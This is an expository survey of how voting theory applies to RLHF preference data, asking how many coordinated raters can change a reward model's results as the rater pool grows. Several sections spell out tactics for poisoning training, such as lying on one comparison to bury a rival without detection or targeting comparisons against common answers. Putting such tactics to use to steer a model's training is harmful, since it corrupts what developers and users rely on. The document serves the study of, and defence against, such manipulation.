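# Coordinated misreporting by raters: how well voting rules resist it as the rater pool grows

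## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Developers of large language models ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Some also ask people to vote on the principles a model should follow. Both methods combine many people's preferences into one result, so anyone who wants a different result has a reason to misreport their preferences. One person misreporting among thousands will rarely change the result, but a coordinated group might. The question is whether a larger pool of people makes such a group harmless.

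Adding raters protects against a coalition of fixed size but does not, in general, protect against one that makes up a fixed share of the pool. The share a coalition needs to succeed depends on the voting rule and on how much the honest raters agree. Most of the evidence is mathematical and comes from some fifty years of theorems about elections. Few studies have tested preference training directly.

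A rater is anyone whose preferences count towards the result, whether a paid annotator, a user or someone drafting a list of principles. A response is one of the alternatives being compared, which election theorists call a "candidate". There are *n* raters and *m* responses.

### How raters' comparisons train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

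Raters can misreport at the second step, when they choose between two responses to a prompt. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026; not Lambert's book of the same title) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One response was "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. For training, that judgement becomes a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

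To get from a heap of such records to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response *y* to response *y′* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Developers then choose the scores that make the collected comparisons most probable, counting honest and strategic answers the same way. Suppose there are only two responses to score, and 60 of 100 raters pick the first. The best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If ten of those 60 raters switch their answer, the lead drops to zero.

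A shift in scores only partly determines how the model's behaviour changes, because in the third step developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and says it is particularly suited to style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Those are roughly the things a coalition of raters could hope to influence.

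Two papers give reasons to think raters might misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand how developers combine their answers. These are arguments about incentives, not documented cases of collusion.

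### Profiles and voting rules

A neural network is an awkward object to prove theorems about, so it helps to start with elections. A profile is the full list of the raters' rankings. A voting rule takes a profile and returns one winning response. Here is a profile with 100 raters and three responses:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
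| 25 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts first places and ignores the rest of each ranking. A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25, so A wins.

The Borda count gives a response one point for each response ranked below it. With three responses, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. A gets 115 points, B 135 and C 50, so B wins.

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the response ranked first on the fewest ballots, and each ballot then counts for its highest-ranked remaining response. The rule removes C first. C's 25 ballots then count for B, which beats A by 60 to 40.

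A Condorcet winner is a response that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. B is the Condorcet winner here, since 60 raters prefer it to A and 75 prefer it to C. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If one rater ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

So with the same honest opinions, A wins under plurality and B wins under the other two rules. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook that applies these rules to preference training, concludes that choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. The choice of rule also changes what a coalition can do.

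### Six raters out of a hundred

Under plurality, the 25 raters who like C best end up with A, the response they like least. They cannot elect C, but if six of them list B first, B wins with 41 first places to A's 40 and C's 19. All six prefer B to A, so they all gain, and they need no help from other raters.

If every group is ten times as large, A leads B by 400 to 350 among 1,000 raters, and changing the winner takes 51 defectors instead of six. With 100,000 raters it takes 5,001. The number of defectors needed grows with the pool, but the share needed stays between five and six per cent. This assumes that the division of opinion stays the same as the pool grows, so A's lead grows in proportion. If rankings are random and independent instead, the lead grows only with the square root of the number of raters, and a much smaller share is enough.

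Other rules can be manipulated in different ways. The Borda count elects B in this profile, but 40 raters prefer A. If 21 of them move B from second place to last, B loses 21 points and falls to 114, one behind A. Instant-runoff voting also elects B, but there the same 40 raters cannot get A elected by misreporting. B would beat A in a final pair by 60 honest ballots to 40, so they would have to get B removed in the first round. That would require A and C to each have at least 35 first places to match B's, or 70 in total, and only 65 raters put something other than B first.

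In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) gives the general definition. A profile is coalitionally manipulable under a rule if a group of raters, of any size, could change their rankings so that a different response wins, and everyone in the group ranks the new winner above the original one in their true ranking. By this definition, the profile above is coalitionally manipulable under plurality and the Borda count, but not under instant-runoff voting.

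### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

One might hope for a rule that no rater could ever exploit. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that hope more or less empty. Take any rule that

- picks a single winner from the raters' rankings without using chance,
- accepts every possible ranking, and
- allows at least three different responses to win.

Then either one rater dictates the result, or there is at least one profile in which a single rater can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting. A rule with no such profile is strategyproof, so under these conditions only dictatorships can be strategyproof. *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems* (Durand, 2015) points out that Gibbard's version also covers ballots that are not rankings, such as numerical grades.

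Dropping any one of these conditions can make a strategyproof rule possible. With only two responses, simple majority voting is strategyproof. If the rule can use chance, it can draw one rater's ballot at random and adopt its first choice. This gives nobody a reason to lie, but it also gives an eccentric rater a chance of deciding the outcome alone. If rankings are restricted so that the responses lie along one scale and every rater likes a response less the further it is from their favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof.

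The first of these exceptions is not safe to rely on in preference training. Raters usually see two responses at a time, but developers pool the comparisons into scores for many responses at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Kleine Buening and colleagues that RLHF is not strategyproof when raters choose with some randomness, meaning that a rater can steer the trained model by changing how often they pick one response over another.

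Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that at least one bad profile exists, but not how common bad profiles are. They could be one in a trillion profiles or nearly all of them. Xia, in *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), surveys a line of results going back to Pazner and Wesley, who proved that under plurality the chance that a single rater can gain tends to zero as raters are added. This happens because one ballot matters only when the two leaders are within a vote or so of each other. Coalitions, however, remain a concern in large elections, as Durand (2025) stresses.

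The useful quantity is therefore a rule's manipulability rate, which is the share of profiles that are coalitionally manipulable under it, or the probability of drawing such a profile at random. The theorem implies that this rate is above zero for any rule that meets its conditions, provided every profile has some chance of being drawn. It still allows the rate to be much lower for some rules than for others.

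### Impartial Culture

Calculating a probability requires a model of how profiles are generated. The classical model is Impartial Culture, which draws each rater's ranking independently and uniformly from all possible rankings. With three responses there are six possible rankings, so each has probability one sixth; with five responses there are 120.

Nobody thinks Impartial Culture describes how raters behave. In a pool of 100, it would put about 17 raters on each of the six rankings of A, B and C, whereas three of those rankings have no raters in the profile above. Theorists keep the model partly because it is convenient, since its only parameters are the numbers of raters and responses, and independent uniform draws are easy to analyze. They also keep it because it is pessimistic. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026)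 describes it as unrealistic but widely regarded as a worst case for various voting properties.

An example shows the reason for the pessimism. Suppose 600 raters choose among three responses by plurality, and they share no opinion that would give one response a larger lead. Each response gets 200 first places on average, so luck decides which one wins under honest reporting, and the winner typically leads the runner-up by about a dozen votes. About 100 raters put the third response first but prefer the runner-up to the winner. Any dozen or so of them could overturn the result by ranking the runner-up first.

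Impartial Culture is widely regarded as a worst case, but that is not proof that nothing could be worse. A rate computed under it is best treated as a demanding benchmark to compare with what real raters do.

### Forecast or regret

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, separates two readings of a rule's manipulability rate. Before the vote, the rate describes exposure to strategic voting. After the vote, it describes how often some honest voters will see the result and wish they had voted otherwise. Under neither reading does a rate of 90% predict that raters will cheat nine times in ten. De Panafieu and his co-authors favour the post-vote reading, especially for large electorates, and credit it to Durand's 2015 thesis and to a 2024 article by Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki.

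The thesis gives a good example of regret from the 2002 French presidential election. In the first round, Jacques Chirac took 19.9% of the vote, Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.9% and Lionel Jospin 16.2%. Jospin was eliminated, and Chirac went on to beat Le Pen with 82.2%. Some polls at the time suggested that Jospin would have beaten any opponent head to head. If so, a majority of voters preferred Jospin to Chirac and could have elected Jospin in the first round by all voting for him. The election was therefore probably manipulable. No such manipulation took place, but many voters had cause to regret their ballots.

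A forecast requires different information, chiefly what voters know and how much they stand to gain. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, a summary of their 2024 article, Eggers and Nowacki describe using preferences from 160 election surveys, covering about 220,000 voters, to compute each voter's expected benefit from voting strategically while uncertain about the result. When voters had fairly precise beliefs about the result and few others voted strategically, the average benefit was about five times higher under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. But when beliefs were precise and everyone else voted honestly, the proportion of voters who could gain something was on average higher under instant-runoff voting, though the gains were smaller. These are benefits to individual voters, not coalitions, but they show that the rule under which more voters can gain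 may still have the lower average benefit.

On either reading, a low manipulability rate is reassuring for someone running a rater pool, because no coalition, however well organised, can gain against honest raters in a profile that is not manipulable. A high rate is weaker evidence of a problem, because it means that opportunities to gain by misreporting are common, but not that anybody could find and use one.

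Finding one takes information. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) observes that theorists typically assume a strategic voter knows both the rules and how everyone else will vote. The six raters in the plurality example need to know that A leads B by five and that C cannot win. An annotator who sees only their own queue of comparisons knows neither. The coalition's members must also stick to the plan, and Durand (2025) acknowledges the standard objection that no binding agreement holds them to it.

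The theorems also assume that everyone outside the coalition keeps reporting honestly. In the earlier Borda count example, 21 of A's supporters put A one point ahead of B by moving B to last place. If just two of B's supporters respond by moving A to last place, A drops to 113 points and B wins again with 114. If all 40 of A's supporters move B to last place and all 35 of B's supporters do the same to A, A finishes with 80 points, B with 95 and C with 125, so C wins even though 75 of the 100 raters honestly rank it last.

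## Identifying the voting rule inside a preference-training pipeline

Developers who fit a reward model to raters' comparisons are in effect running an election, but they rarely name the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, as implicit aggregation rules. To identify a pipeline's voting rule, one needs to know which pairs of responses raters compare, whether developers merge several raters' answers before fitting, which loss they minimise, and how freely the reward model can assign scores.

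### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks by Borda count

Take a fixed set of responses to one prompt. Let *n*(*a*,*b*) be the number of raters who preferred response *a* to response *b*, and let *r*(*a*) be the score of *a*. Write σ(*x*) for 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), so that the Bradley–Terry chance of *a* beating *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). To fit the scores, developers minimise the loss

L = − Σ *n*(*a*,*b*) · ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

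where the sum runs over every ordered pair. Each comparison adds a cost that depends on how surprising the rater's answer was. If the preferred response already leads by two points, the cost is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the cost is about 2.13.

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*a*) to zero gives, for every response *a*,

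Σ *N*(*a*,*c*) · σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)) = Σ *n*(*a*,*c*)

where both sums run over the other responses *c*, and *N*(*a*,*c*) is the number of times raters compared *a* with *c*. The right side is the number of comparisons that *a* won. The left side is the number that the fitted model expects it to win. So the best fit matches each response's total wins, though it may get every individual pair slightly wrong.

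Suppose raters compared all pairs equally often. If *a* has a higher score than *b*, it has a better chance than *b* of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating *b*. It therefore has more expected wins, and so more actual wins, which means that ranking by score is the same as ranking by total wins. When every rater judges every pair, each win is one Borda point, so a response's total wins are its Borda count.

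If each of the 100 raters in the earlier profile compares every pair of A, B and C, the best-fitting scores are about 1.25 for B, 0.96 for A and 0 for C:

| Comparison | Raters who chose the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 40% | 43% |
| A against C | 75% | 72% |
| B against C | 75% | 78% |

The predictions don't match any of the three percentages, but they add up to 115 wins for A, 135 for B and 50 for C, the same as the earlier Borda points.

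*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for raters who disagree. It treats a rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the answer but is not an input to the reward model. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The paper credits Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results for a setting without hidden context.

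The Borda count can pass over a response that most raters like best. In one published example, scaled here to 100 raters, 60 rank the responses X, Y, Z, 30 rank them Y, Z, X, and 10 rank them Z, Y, X. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But Y beats Z by 90 to 10, which gives Y 130 pairwise wins to X's 120, so the reward model scores Y highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport, since election theorists have long known that the Borda count creates one. The earlier example of 21 raters who bury B also applies here. Each of them only has to lie about one comparison, saying that C is better than B. B's wins over C drop from 75 to 54, which is just enough to put A ahead. None of the false answers involves A, so an auditor checking for suspicious support for A would find nothing.

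The fitted scores change less sharply than the election result. B's lead of 0.29 over A becomes a lead of about 0.01 for A, which is nearly a tie. If all 40 of A's supporters misreport, A leads by about 0.27. In an election, 21 liars change the winner but 20 have no effect. Each false answer shifts a reward model's scores slightly, so even a coalition too small to change the winner can reduce a rival's lead. Manipulability rates don't measure this effect because they count only changes of winner.

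### What breaks the link to Borda

The derivation holds only if every pair is compared equally often. In the profile with X, Y and Z, if developers collect 150 comparisons of X with Y for every 100 of each other pair, X and Y get equal scores. With any more comparisons between them, X wins, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Whoever decides which pairs to show can therefore change the winner, and so can a coalition whose members choose which comparisons to answer.

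Uneven sampling is normal in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers generate both responses with the language model they are training, so common kinds of answer come up more often than rare ones. If the two responses are independent draws, the best-fitting reward model ranks each response by its chance of beating an opponent drawn from the same language model. This is a Borda count that weights each opponent by how often the model produces it. To lower a rival's score efficiently, a coalition would rank it below common answers, since a defeat by an answer the model almost never produces barely lowers the score.

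The other assumption is that the reward model can give any response any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they cannot produce every ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear rewards, which score each response by a weighted sum of a fixed set of numerical features. They point out that no such reward can implement the Borda count in general. They also proved that fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response should be ranked higher.

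The proof uses responses *a*, *b* and *c*, plus a near-copy of each. Most raters prefer *a* to *b*, and *a* differs from *b* only in having more of the first feature, so the fit gives that feature a positive weight. The near-copy of *c* has slightly less of the first feature than *c* and a very small extra amount of the second. Every rater slightly prefers the copy, but the weights that best fit the raters' large disagreements put it below *c*.

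This theorem shows what can happen, and its authors stress that their results are theoretical. It also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method for learning linear rewards that produces fewer such violations than linear Bradley–Terry fitting, on both synthetic and real preference data. Results about coalitions under the Borda count therefore describe a reward model only approximately, and nobody has a general bound on the error.

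### Majority labels give the Copeland rule

Suppose several raters judge each pair of responses, and developers record only which response the majority preferred. Each pair then counts once, whether the margin was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The condition for the best fit is the same as before, except that a response's "wins" are now the number of opponents it beats by majority. This number is its Copeland score, and the Copeland rule elects the response with the highest score. Xiao and colleagues proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to majority labels ranks responses by Copeland score.

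In the profile with X, Y and Z, X beats both opponents, Y beats one and Z beats none. Majority labels therefore put X first, whereas pooled labels put Y first. A Condorcet winner always has the highest possible Copeland score because it beats every opponent.

If a response wins all its majority comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so the best score is infinite. The lemma in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* assumes a finite best fit, so it doesn't cover this case. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty for large scores, and their argument still gives the right order when the data are majority labels.

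Under this rule, a coalition's lies have no effect unless they flip a majority label. When the same 21 raters falsely prefer C to B, B still beats C by 54 to 46, so the label stays the same. With 26 liars, the label flips. B then beats A, A beats C and C beats B, so all three have a Copeland score of one. A's supporters cannot get A beyond this tie, even if all 40 of them lie. But majority labels do not make every profile safer. If the honest vote between B and C had been 51 to 49, two liars would have flipped the label, and the flipped label would have counted as much as a unanimous one.

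Majority labels do not fix the problem with restricted features either. Ge and colleagues proved that, with linear rewards, any rule that uses only the winner of each majority comparison can violate Pareto optimality. They designed a variant of the Copeland rule that avoids this by first excluding any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.

### Other losses, and rules that comparisons cannot support

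Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) classify several losses by the voting rule they imply. They describe the exponential and hinge losses, two standard alternatives to Bradley–Terry, as Borda-like. They also discuss Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This method minimises an equivalent objective, so the Borda argument applies to the scores implied by the language model's probabilities.

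One of their new losses approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts as few of the raters' individual comparisons as possible. In the profile with X, Y and Z, the ranking X, Y, Z contradicts 90 of the 300 comparisons and the ranking Y, X, Z contradicts 110, so X comes first. The loss for one comparison is σ(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the score lead of the rater's preferred response and τ is a small positive number. This loss is close to 0 if the scores put the pair in the rater's order and close to 1 if they do not. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss for contradicting a rater instead keeps growing as the score gap widens. An and colleagues proved that as τ shrinks to zero, minimising their loss leads to the Kemeny ranking, or to the best ranking that the reward model can represent.

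There is reason to doubt that minimising their "soft Copeland" loss over many pairs ranks responses by Copeland score. They proved only that it puts a single pair in majority order. As the loss approaches a step function, each comparison adds −1 to the loss if the scores agree with the rater and +1 if they do not. Minimising the total then means minimising the number of disagreements with raters, which is again the Kemeny rule.

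They tested their losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, fitting a separate score to each alternative without using a language model. When the preferences came from a mixture of groups, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to pick the Condorcet winner, and both new losses did better. These results support the mathematics but don't show how the losses behave in a full training run.

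A loss that uses only the share of raters preferring each response in a pair cannot implement some voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that among rules that award points by position, the Borda count is the only one that these shares determine, which excludes plurality. The shares don't determine the instant-runoff winner either. Suppose 40 raters rank A, B, C, another 20 rank B, A, C, and 40 rank C, B, A. Instant-runoff voting removes B and then elects A. If 20 of the A, B, C ballots and 20 of the C, B, A ballots are replaced with 20 B, A, C ballots and 20 C, A, B ballots, every pairwise total stays the same, but the rule removes A and elects B. A developer who wants instant-runoff voting has to collect rankings, or enough comparisons from each rater to reconstruct one.

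### Which raters count towards *n*

In the election theorems, all *n* raters rank the same *m* responses, which rarely happens in preference training. A company may employ thousands of raters, but according to Xiao and colleagues, usually no more than one of them labels any given comparison, because a second label would double the cost. They argue this from cost and published descriptions, without counting raters in datasets, and they note that some studies assume majority labels instead. They also quote OpenAI's 2022 account of training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Each rater ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons from one person.

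If the reward model learned about each prompt separately, the one rater who labeled a prompt would be a dictator for that prompt. Dictatorship is strategyproof, so the rater would have no reason to lie about the ranking. Raters have a reason to lie because each label also influences what the model learns about other prompts.

Xiao and colleagues proved that when exactly one rater labels each pair, ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. But this is the Condorcet winner among the collected labels, which may not be the response the whole pool would choose. In the profile with A, B and C, B is the pool's Condorcet winner. If each of the three pairs gets its own randomly drawn rater, B wins both of its comparisons only 45% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons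 30% of the time and C 6%, and the remaining 19% of draws produce a cycle. One label per pair is a very small sample, and a coalition member assigned to a pair decides it alone.

Other raters' choices affect the reward for a given answer through the reward model's generalisation. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a plain answer and a friendly one, and each prompt is judged by a different rater. If 600 raters choose the friendly answer, a reward model that registers only tone will treat their choices as 1,000 votes on one question and give friendly answers a reward 0.41 higher than plain ones. If the reward model instead memorises every prompt, the result is 1,000 separate elections with one voter each. Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has a formula for where.

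This also explains how the same loss could lead Siththaranjan et al. to the Borda count and Xiao et al. to a rule that respects Condorcet winners. Siththaranjan et al. assume unlimited comparisons of each pair by varying raters, while Xiao et al. assume exactly one. The more a reward model treats different comparisons as instances of the same question, the closer the result comes to a Borda count over the whole pool.

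The relevant *n* is the number of raters whose labels influence the score a coalition wants to change. This may be nearly everyone for general matters such as tone or length, but very few for a narrow topic. Twenty coordinated raters are 0.2% of a pool of 10,000, but if they supply 20 of the 50 labels about one country's politics, they hold 40% of the vote on that topic. Because raters do unequal amounts of work, a coalition's share of the relevant labels measures its weight better than its share of the headcount. Hiring more raters helps only to the extent that they label comparisons that affect the score the coalition is targeting.

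### When a rater can be said to misreport

So far, a misreport has meant an answer that differs from the rater's own preference. Many developers, however, ask raters to apply guidelines regardless of their own views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may have, and what counts as a misreport depends on the role.

Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases that the developers have no time to settle. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater who dislikes a response but marks it as better because the guidelines say so is reporting correctly. A rater misreports by following personal taste, or a coalition's plan, against what the developers would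 have said. The voting results still apply if "honest ranking" means the ranking that the guidelines imply. Unlike election officials, developers can also defend against misreporting by comparing raters' answers with their own and overruling the rater.

Raters may instead provide evidence about something the developers do not already know. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness in this category. Its developers let raters interpret both words as they saw fit and did not filter raters by agreement. When raters are providing evidence, a misreport is an answer that the rater does not believe. If the question is what the wider community would find offensive, a rater can misreport by giving a sincere personal opinion.

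Finally, raters may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. In this role, the process is meant to collect their preferences, and strategic misreporting means the same thing as in an election. Developers are also least entitled to remove raters for disagreeing when raters have this role. In Coyne's account, developers suppress the independence on which raters' authority rests when they select raters who agree with them and override raters who deviate. Screening for unusual answers might catch a coalition, but it would also remove honest raters with minority views.

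Vague instructions make the roles hard to tell apart. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that such wording leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Two honest raters can then disagree because they are answering different questions, so an investigator has little basis for calling either answer false.

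The raters' role also affects the choice of voting rule. When raters extend the developers' judgement, Coyne thinks a yes-or-no result is usually enough, because disagreement is mostly noise. That supports using majority labels, which lead to the Copeland rule. When raters provide evidence about what a community prefers, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, because developers want to know how opinion is divided. Pooled labels keep the percentages and lead to the Borda count. When raters have authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, but Coyne thinks the choice needs a further argument about fairness.

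| Pipeline | Implied rule | Relevant *n* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many raters judge every pair equally often; Bradley–Terry loss on all their labels | Borda count | Raters per pair |
| The same, with pairs drawn from the language model's own outputs | Borda count weighted towards common opponents | Raters per pair, weighted by labels supplied |
| Many raters judge every pair; Bradley–Terry loss on majority labels | Copeland | Raters per pair |
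| Many raters judge every pair; loss that approximates a count of contradictions | Kemeny, among rankings the reward model can represent | Raters per pair |
| One rater per pair, with little generalisation between prompts | Copeland on single labels | One |
| One rater per pair, with strong generalisation between prompts | Approximately Borda | Raters whose labels cover similar prompts |
| Linear reward on fixed features | No standard rule; may contradict unanimous preferences | All raters whose labels affect the shared weights |

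## How many raters a coalition needs as the pool grows

Under Impartial Culture, each rater's ranking is random, so the winner leads only by chance. With *n* raters, this lead is typically proportional to √*n*, and so is the number of raters who must misreport to overturn it. A larger pool therefore protects against a coalition of fixed size but not against one that makes up a fixed share of the pool.

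### Where the square root comes from

This example uses the Borda count with three responses, because a reward model fitted to pooled labels comes close to it. A rater who ranks A, C, B gives A two points more than B. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B each give A one point more than B, and the other three rankings favour B by the same amounts. If all six rankings are equally likely, one rater's gap between A and B averages zero, so its variance is the average of its square, (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/6 = 2.

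Variances of independent quantities add, so the total gap over *n* raters has variance 2*n* and standard deviation √(2*n*). For 10,000 raters, the standard deviation is about 141 points. A and B each collect roughly 10,000 points, and about two times in three they finish within 141 points of each other. For a million raters it is 1,414 points, so a pool 100 times as large makes the typical gap only ten times as large.

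Suppose A leads and B is second. A rater who honestly ranks B, A, C can move A to last place, and a rater who honestly ranks C, B, A can move B to first. Either misreport narrows A's lead over B by one point. A rater who ranks B, C, A already helps B against A as much as one ballot can. Under Impartial Culture, about 3,333 of the 10,000 raters hold one of the two rankings that allow a useful misreport, which is far more than a coalition needs.

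The 141 points describe the gap between two responses picked in advance. The winner and the runner-up are usually closer together than that. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, calculated how many raters it takes on average to close the winner's lead. With three responses the answer is 0.846√*n* for the Borda count and 0.488√*n* for plurality. Here are their results for a pool of 10,000:

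| Responses | Borda count | Plurality | One point for each response in a rater's top half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 85 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 37 | 42 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

With an odd number of responses, the "top half" rounds down. Adding responses makes it easier for a coalition to succeed, partly because the top responses have closer scores. Under the Borda count, each misreport can also change the scores more. With ten responses, one rater can shift the gap between the top two by as much as eight points.

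A coalition that closes the winner's lead over the runner-up can still fail, because a third response may overtake both. Pritchard and Slinko give an example with six raters. Two rank the responses A, B, C, and the other four each hold a different one of the rankings B, A, C; B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. B wins with seven points to A's six and C's five. If the two A, B, C raters both move B to last place, B drops to five points, but C rises to seven and wins, and C is their least preferred response. In a large pool under Impartial Culture, this rarely stops a coalition working for the runner-up, because it can recruit raters who honestly rank the third response first, and their misreports take points away from that response. For the rules in the table, the average size of the smallest successful coalition is therefore about the number of raters needed to close the lead.

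### Coalitions of fixed size

Peleg (1979), in *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes*, proved that a broad class of voting rules becomes immune to single manipulators in the limit, as the number of raters *n* grows. The class includes every positional scoring rule, meaning a rule that awards points according to a response's place in each ranking. According to *The Impact of a Coalition*, Peleg also noted that the result extends to any coalition whose size grows more slowly than √*n*.

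Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, calculated how quickly the risk of successful misreporting falls as the pool grows. One rater can shift the gap between two responses by at most a fixed number of points, so *k* raters can change the order only if the gap is within *k* times that number. With *n* raters, gaps spread over a range of order √*n*, so the chance of one that small is roughly proportional to *k*/√*n*. For the Borda count with three responses, they found that two given responses finish close enough for one more rater to reverse them 22.5% of the time when there are six other raters and 7.9% of the time when there are fifty. The chance falls by a factor of 2.85, very close to the 2.89 that a square-root law predicts.

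Baharad and Neeman do not require raters to be independent. They allow "local" correlation, in which a rater's ranking is correlated with those of nearby raters but very little with those of distant ones. In one of their examples, the correlation between two members of a sequence halves with every step between them. If raters' score gaps behaved like that, the total gap would be √3 (about 1.7) times as large as with independent raters. The coalition would need about 1.7 times as many members, but the number would still grow with √*n*.

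This kind of dependence is fairly narrow. It could describe raters who sit together and compare notes, but not an influence on the whole pool, such as shared training material, because that correlation would not fade with distance. Baharad and Neeman also require each rater to be equally likely to hold every ranking, which rules out any common leaning. They suspected that one of their conditions would hold for Impartial Anonymous Culture, a model in which every possible count of rankings is equally likely. The model cannot meet all of their conditions, because it makes any two raters equally correlated however far apart they are, and the chance of manipulation falls at a different rate under it.

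In *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?*, Slinko returned to Impartial Culture and proved that, for any coalition size *k*, the chance that some *k* raters could change the winner is at most a constant times *k*/√*n*. The constant depends on the rule and the number of responses. The bound counts every change of winner, including those the coalition would dislike, so it also limits the chance of manipulation. It applies to rules that give fewer points at each step down the ranking, such as the Borda count, but not to plurality.

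A badly designed rule can remain open to manipulation by a single rater however large the pool grows. Baharad and Neeman describe one for three responses and an odd number of raters. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it elects A if an even number of raters put A first, and B if the number is odd. In a large pool under Impartial Culture, about 8.8% of profiles have no Condorcet winner, and in each of these a single rater can change the result to one they prefer. Adding raters never brings the rate below that. The rule is impractical, but it shows that resistance to manipulation depends on the rule as well as the size of the pool.

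### Xia's theorem

These results left a gap. Upper bounds show that small coalitions rarely succeed, but they don't show that coalitions succeed as often as the bounds allow. For a single rater under the Borda count or instant-runoff voting, the best general lower bound was of order 1/*n*^67, which is about 10^−268 for a pool of 10,000. Xia closed the gap in *The Impact of a Coalition*. For a fixed number of responses, at least three, and a large enough pool under Impartial Culture,

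P(some coalition of at most *B* raters can succeed) is of order min(*B*/√*n*, 1).

"Of order" means that the probability lies between two positive constant multiples of the expression on the right. The theorem covers positional scoring rules with whole-number points (including plurality and the Borda count), instant-runoff voting, the Copeland rule and three other rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. While *B* is well below √*n*, each additional coalition member raises the chance of success by an amount of order 1/√*n*.

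The proof is geometric. With three responses there are six possible rankings, so the numbers of raters who hold each ranking form a point in six-dimensional space. The voting rule divides this space into regions, one for each winner, with flat boundaries between them. When *B* raters change their ballots, the point moves a distance at most proportional to *B*. A profile is therefore open to manipulation only if its point lies in a slab along a boundary, with thickness proportional to *B*.

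Under Impartial Culture, profiles form a cloud with a width of order √*n* around the point where all rankings are equally common. All responses tie at that point, so the cloud is centred on the boundaries. Only a profile's position across the slab determines whether it falls inside, so the chance that it does is roughly the slab's thickness divided by the cloud's width, or *B*/√*n*. Proving this was hard because the usual normal approximation has an error of order 1/√*n*, which is as large as the probability itself for a coalition of one. Xia had to estimate the number of whole-number points in the slab more directly.

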